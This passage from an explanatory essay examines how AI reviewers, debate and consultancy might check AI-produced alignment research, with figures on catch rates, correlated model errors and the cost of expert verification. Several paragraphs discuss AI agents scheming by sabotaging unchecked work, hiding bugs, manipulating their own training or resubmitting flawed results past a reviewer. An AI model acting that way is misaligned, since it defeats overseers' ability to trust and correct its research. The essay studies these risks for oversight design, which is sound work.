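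Missing information was the hardest to notice. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught them too easily, so later sets also included deletions from the papers. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One paper had lost its statement about preregistration and its assurance that it reported every measure the researchers took. A careful reader would have asked about both. A failed control experiment left out of an alignment paper would be similarly hard to notice.

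False alarms use up some of the time that AI reviewers save. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers. Some matched no planted error, and nobody checked how many of those were right. An expert who spent five minutes on each comment would need over four hours per paper. Nguyen and colleagues released a review tool to the public, and its users complained most often about false positives and trivial criticisms.

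*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a more selective AI checker, which flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, about five per paper. People confirmed 263 of them (83.2%) and judged 86 to be substantive. The checker caught only 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

Like the *BMJ* trial, all of these tests put the errors in the text of papers, so they don't show how well AI reviewers find flaws in an experiment's code or data. Zubeldia and colleagues also deliberately left out questions of novelty and significance.

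### When author and reviewer share blind spots

In delegated research, AI would both write the results and review them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents may share weights, architectures, training data and biases from their training signal. If an agent believes that counting formal words measures a model's personality, a second copy of it may find nothing wrong with the method. The AI reviewers of the two rejected NeurIPS papers did raise many of the right objections, so the errors of AI writers and reviewers do not overlap completely.

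Using several different models helps, but much less than one might hope. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in their main system each caught between 33% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If the models had missed errors independently, together they would have caught about 99%, but they caught 83.3%. Some of this gap exists because certain errors are hard for every model to catch, as also happens with groups of human inspectors.

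Other evidence comes from simpler tasks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If that trend continues, shared blind spots would grow just as people came to depend more on AI reviewers.

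Researchers disagree about whether an AI reviewer from another company would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging which of two answers is better, found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. A laboratory should probably still use a different company's model, since this costs little, but it shouldn't treat two approvals as independent evidence.

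A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* adds that science corrects its errors partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If closely related models did most of the research and reviewing, the field would lose some of that protection.

### What it costs to trust an AI reviewer

Suppose the invented team of 20 researchers has an AI reviewer read all 8,000 of its candidate results, 1,600 of which are flawed, and discards whatever the reviewer rejects. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never rejects a sound result. A good reviewer catches 80% of the flawed results, while one that shares the agents' blind spots catches only 40%.

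| AI reviewer's catch rate | Flawed results accepted | Flawed share of accepted results | Chance that ten accepted results are all sound | Expert hours per result to raise that chance to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 1,600 | 20% | 11% | 63 |
| 40% | 960 | 13% | 25% | 53 |
| 80% | 320 | 4.8% | 61% | 31 |

The 80% reviewer leaves a flaw rate not much higher than the 3.3% that remained after 40-hour human reviews, and it covers ten times as many results. That would be a large gain for exploratory work. A safety assessment that depended on ten results would still need people, but for 310 hours instead of 630.

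The last column assumes that people find the remaining flaws as easily as they find flaws in general. They may not, since the AI reviewer will have removed the obvious ones. If the remaining flaws take people twice as long to find, the required time rises back to 62 hours per result and the saving almost disappears.

The reviewer is less effective when agents can resubmit rejected work. If each new version of a flawed result has an independent 20% chance of getting through, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five versions will. The team could reduce this risk by limiting resubmissions or by keeping a second reviewer that the agents never encounter.

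The team also has to find out which reviewer it has. To measure a catch rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, it has to test the reviewer on this many flawed results:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If one result in five is flawed, experts would have to examine about 1,230 results to find 246 flaws. At 40 hours per result, that would take 49,200 hours, or about a year and a half of the whole team's time. By then the agents and the reviewer would probably be out of date. The test would also include only flaws that experts had found, so a reviewer could catch 80% of them and still miss every flaw that people overlook.

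Ruling out the bad reviewer takes much less work. Given 20 known flaws, a reviewer that catches 80% would find about 16 and one that catches 40% would find about 8, so the team would seldom confuse them. Finding 20 flaws takes about 100 reviews, or 4,000 hours, an eighth of the team's year. A test of this size may be enough to decide whether an AI reviewer is worth running, but it would not support a claim that accepted results are 95% reliable.

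Planting flaws takes even less expert time. If an expert took four hours to plant each one, 246 would take under 1,000 hours. But the measured catch rate depends on which flaws the experts plant, as Litvak found when the first set proved too easy. Litvak also warns that nobody knows how well planted errors match natural ones. The team could instead use real flaws that were discovered later, as Anthropic did with its old bugs, but this would leave out flaws that nobody has discovered.

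### How a debate works

An AI reviewer gives people a list of objections, and they still have to work out which ones are right. Scalable oversight methods are meant to make that judgement easier too. In critique, a model points out faults and a person assesses them. In decomposition, people or models break a hard question into smaller ones whose answers settle the original. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, has two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge.

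Suppose one of the invented team's agents reports that a new training method makes a model more honest. A debate about this result might go as follows:

1. One model has to defend the result and another has to attack it. In training, each earns a reward when the judge decides in its favour.
2. The defender opens by pointing out that the model's score on 1,000 honesty questions rose from 70% to 85%.
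3. The critic replies that many of these questions were in the training data, so the model may have memorised the answers.
4. The defender responds that a program removed duplicate questions before training.
5. The critic quotes the line of code that does this. It removes only exact copies, and the critic shows three training questions that are reworded test questions.
6. The judge, a member of the team, reads the line of code and compares the three pairs of questions. The defender can still win by showing that the score also rose on questions with no reworded copy in the training data. If it can't, the critic wins.

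The judge has examined one line of code and three pairs of questions instead of auditing the whole experiment. Ideally, a false conclusion depends on at least one false step, and the critic has a reason to lead the judge straight to it. If each debate took an hour of expert time, the team could judge all 8,000 candidates in a quarter of its working year.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal debate protocols can ensure that catching a wrong claim takes only a few human judgements. But a person may carry out a check incorrectly, so the paper bases its own guarantees on two rates that somebody has to supply for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs it incorrectly.

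### What happens when people judge debates

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance. The paper also describes the benefit of debate as carrying over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

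*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people who began with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. A judge's starting opinion therefore affects how much debate helps, which could matter for experts who already favour a theory of how models behave.

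These results suggest that an opponent helps people judge. But the judges in the 2026 experiment were still wrong more than 40% of the time, so a laboratory could not rely on a single such verdict. Alignment experts judging work in their own field would presumably do better, but they might gain less from the debate.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline for judging debate. In the usual design, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and no laboratory would keep using an adviser that was wrong that often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead compares debate with an adviser that has no critic but doesn't have to defend false answers.

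The handicapped adviser, or consultant, shows what can go wrong when a person hears from only one AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments in which consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A single expert reading an agent's report could therefore become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable.

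If AI systems could also judge the debates, people would have even less to do. The evidence that they can is mixed. In the 2026 paper, weaker AI judges did not improve through debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The AI judges may have done better simply because they knew more about COVID-19.

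Debate may also become less effective as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Judgement and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues question whether these methods will work for safety assessments, partly because breaking up a fuzzy task often produces smaller fuzzy tasks. Most existing methods assume that a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. But assessing a new model can require deciding, for example, how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new one. A mistake in that decision could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment.

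Even fairly reliable judgements can add up to an unreliable conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts and a person has an independent 98% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance that all 20 judgements are correct is 67%. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often this is true in alignment research an open question.

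Their other objection is about combining judgments of the parts into one assessment. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, so refuting one necessary step refutes the conclusion, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. Suppose four experiments each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all four are misleading is 0.16%. If they all depend on the same assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A judge could assess every experiment correctly and still be wrong about the combined risk by a factor of 125.

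A critic could point out that two experiments use the same dataset, and a judge could easily check that. The objection is stronger for connections that neither debater knows about. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at the same time.

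One suggestion is to borrow from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed using Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. An expert could inspect such a map much faster than the research behind it. But somebody has to decide which connections to include and how strong they are, which is itself a fuzzy judgement.

### Judging the researcher instead of the result

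Debate and AI review are both ways to check the result itself. Carlsmith points out that people can also evaluate the process that produced it. For example, a reader could evaluate a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by finding out who wrote it and how well other physicists reviewed it.

People normally combine the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a long and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented one so detailed. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could easily make it up.

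How closely a reviewer has to examine work also depends on what they know about how it was done. A manager's checks may catch an employee's honest programming mistakes but miss bugs the employee deliberately hid. Those checks are good enough if the manager has strong reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything. Researchers often have such reasons to trust a colleague, but they may find it harder to get them for an AI agent.

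Researchers can test how an AI system's good behaviour generalises to problems that experts can't judge. If experts can judge problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a system trained on level 2 would do well on level 3. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Even a tool that only ruled out some kinds of deception would make the model's results easier to trust.

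This evidence is much weaker if the agent is scheming, because it could do good work where it expected people to check, and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting and preventing scheming especially important for judging the process. Unannounced checks would make it harder for the agent to predict when it will be checked, but they would not help on problems where the agent knows that people can't judge the answer.

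### Trusting an AI researcher more than people

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that "we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. If people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, this model could too, and would presumably be much faster.

Leike's standard is a comparison with people, who are often poor reviewers. In the invented team, careful 40-hour human reviews left 3.3% of accepted results flawed. If the agents' unchecked work were flawed less often than that, the team could use it directly and be no worse off. Requiring human review could even do harm if reviewers rejected sound findings they didn't understand.

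The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment is not good enough for AI systems to take over alignment research. It cites unsolved problems with dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attacks, and argues that models are still far from reliable enough for high-stakes uses. Better models might be reliable enough, but a laboratory would need evidence of this, and much of that evidence would have to come from work that experts had checked.

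The invented team could collect some of this evidence with a fairly small share of its time. If about 90 random checks found no flaws, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.3% of the agents' results had flaws that experts could detect. The checks would take 3,600 hours, about a ninth of the team's year. But the agents would have to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. With a true flaw rate of 3%, they would have only a 6% chance of passing all 90 checks, compared with 64% at a rate of 0.5%.

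Passing would justify trusting the agent only on work similar to what the experts had checked. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that nobody can directly measure how well an agent's skill carries over to a task without a way to evaluate performance on it. An agent that predicts the results of existing honesty tests very well might still be bad at designing a test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, practising on them may not help.

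Some hard problems have answers that a laboratory could use for testing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing an agent on research that finished after its training data ends, so that people know the outcome and the agent doesn't. They also suggest tasks that only specialists can judge. Non-specialists would supervise the agent, and specialists would then check whether the supervision had worked. Good performance on both would justify trust much better than a record of routine experiments, but laboratories would still have to extrapolate to questions that no specialist can answer.

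Trusting an AI researcher this much wouldn't require people to withdraw completely. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the research is safe or good. He notes that even an AI far better at research than any person could still work under some human supervision.

A laboratory would have to repeat the tests whenever it replaced the agents. If the hypothetical team replaced its agents every three months and made 90 checks each time, it would spend 14,400 hours a year on testing, or 45% of its time.
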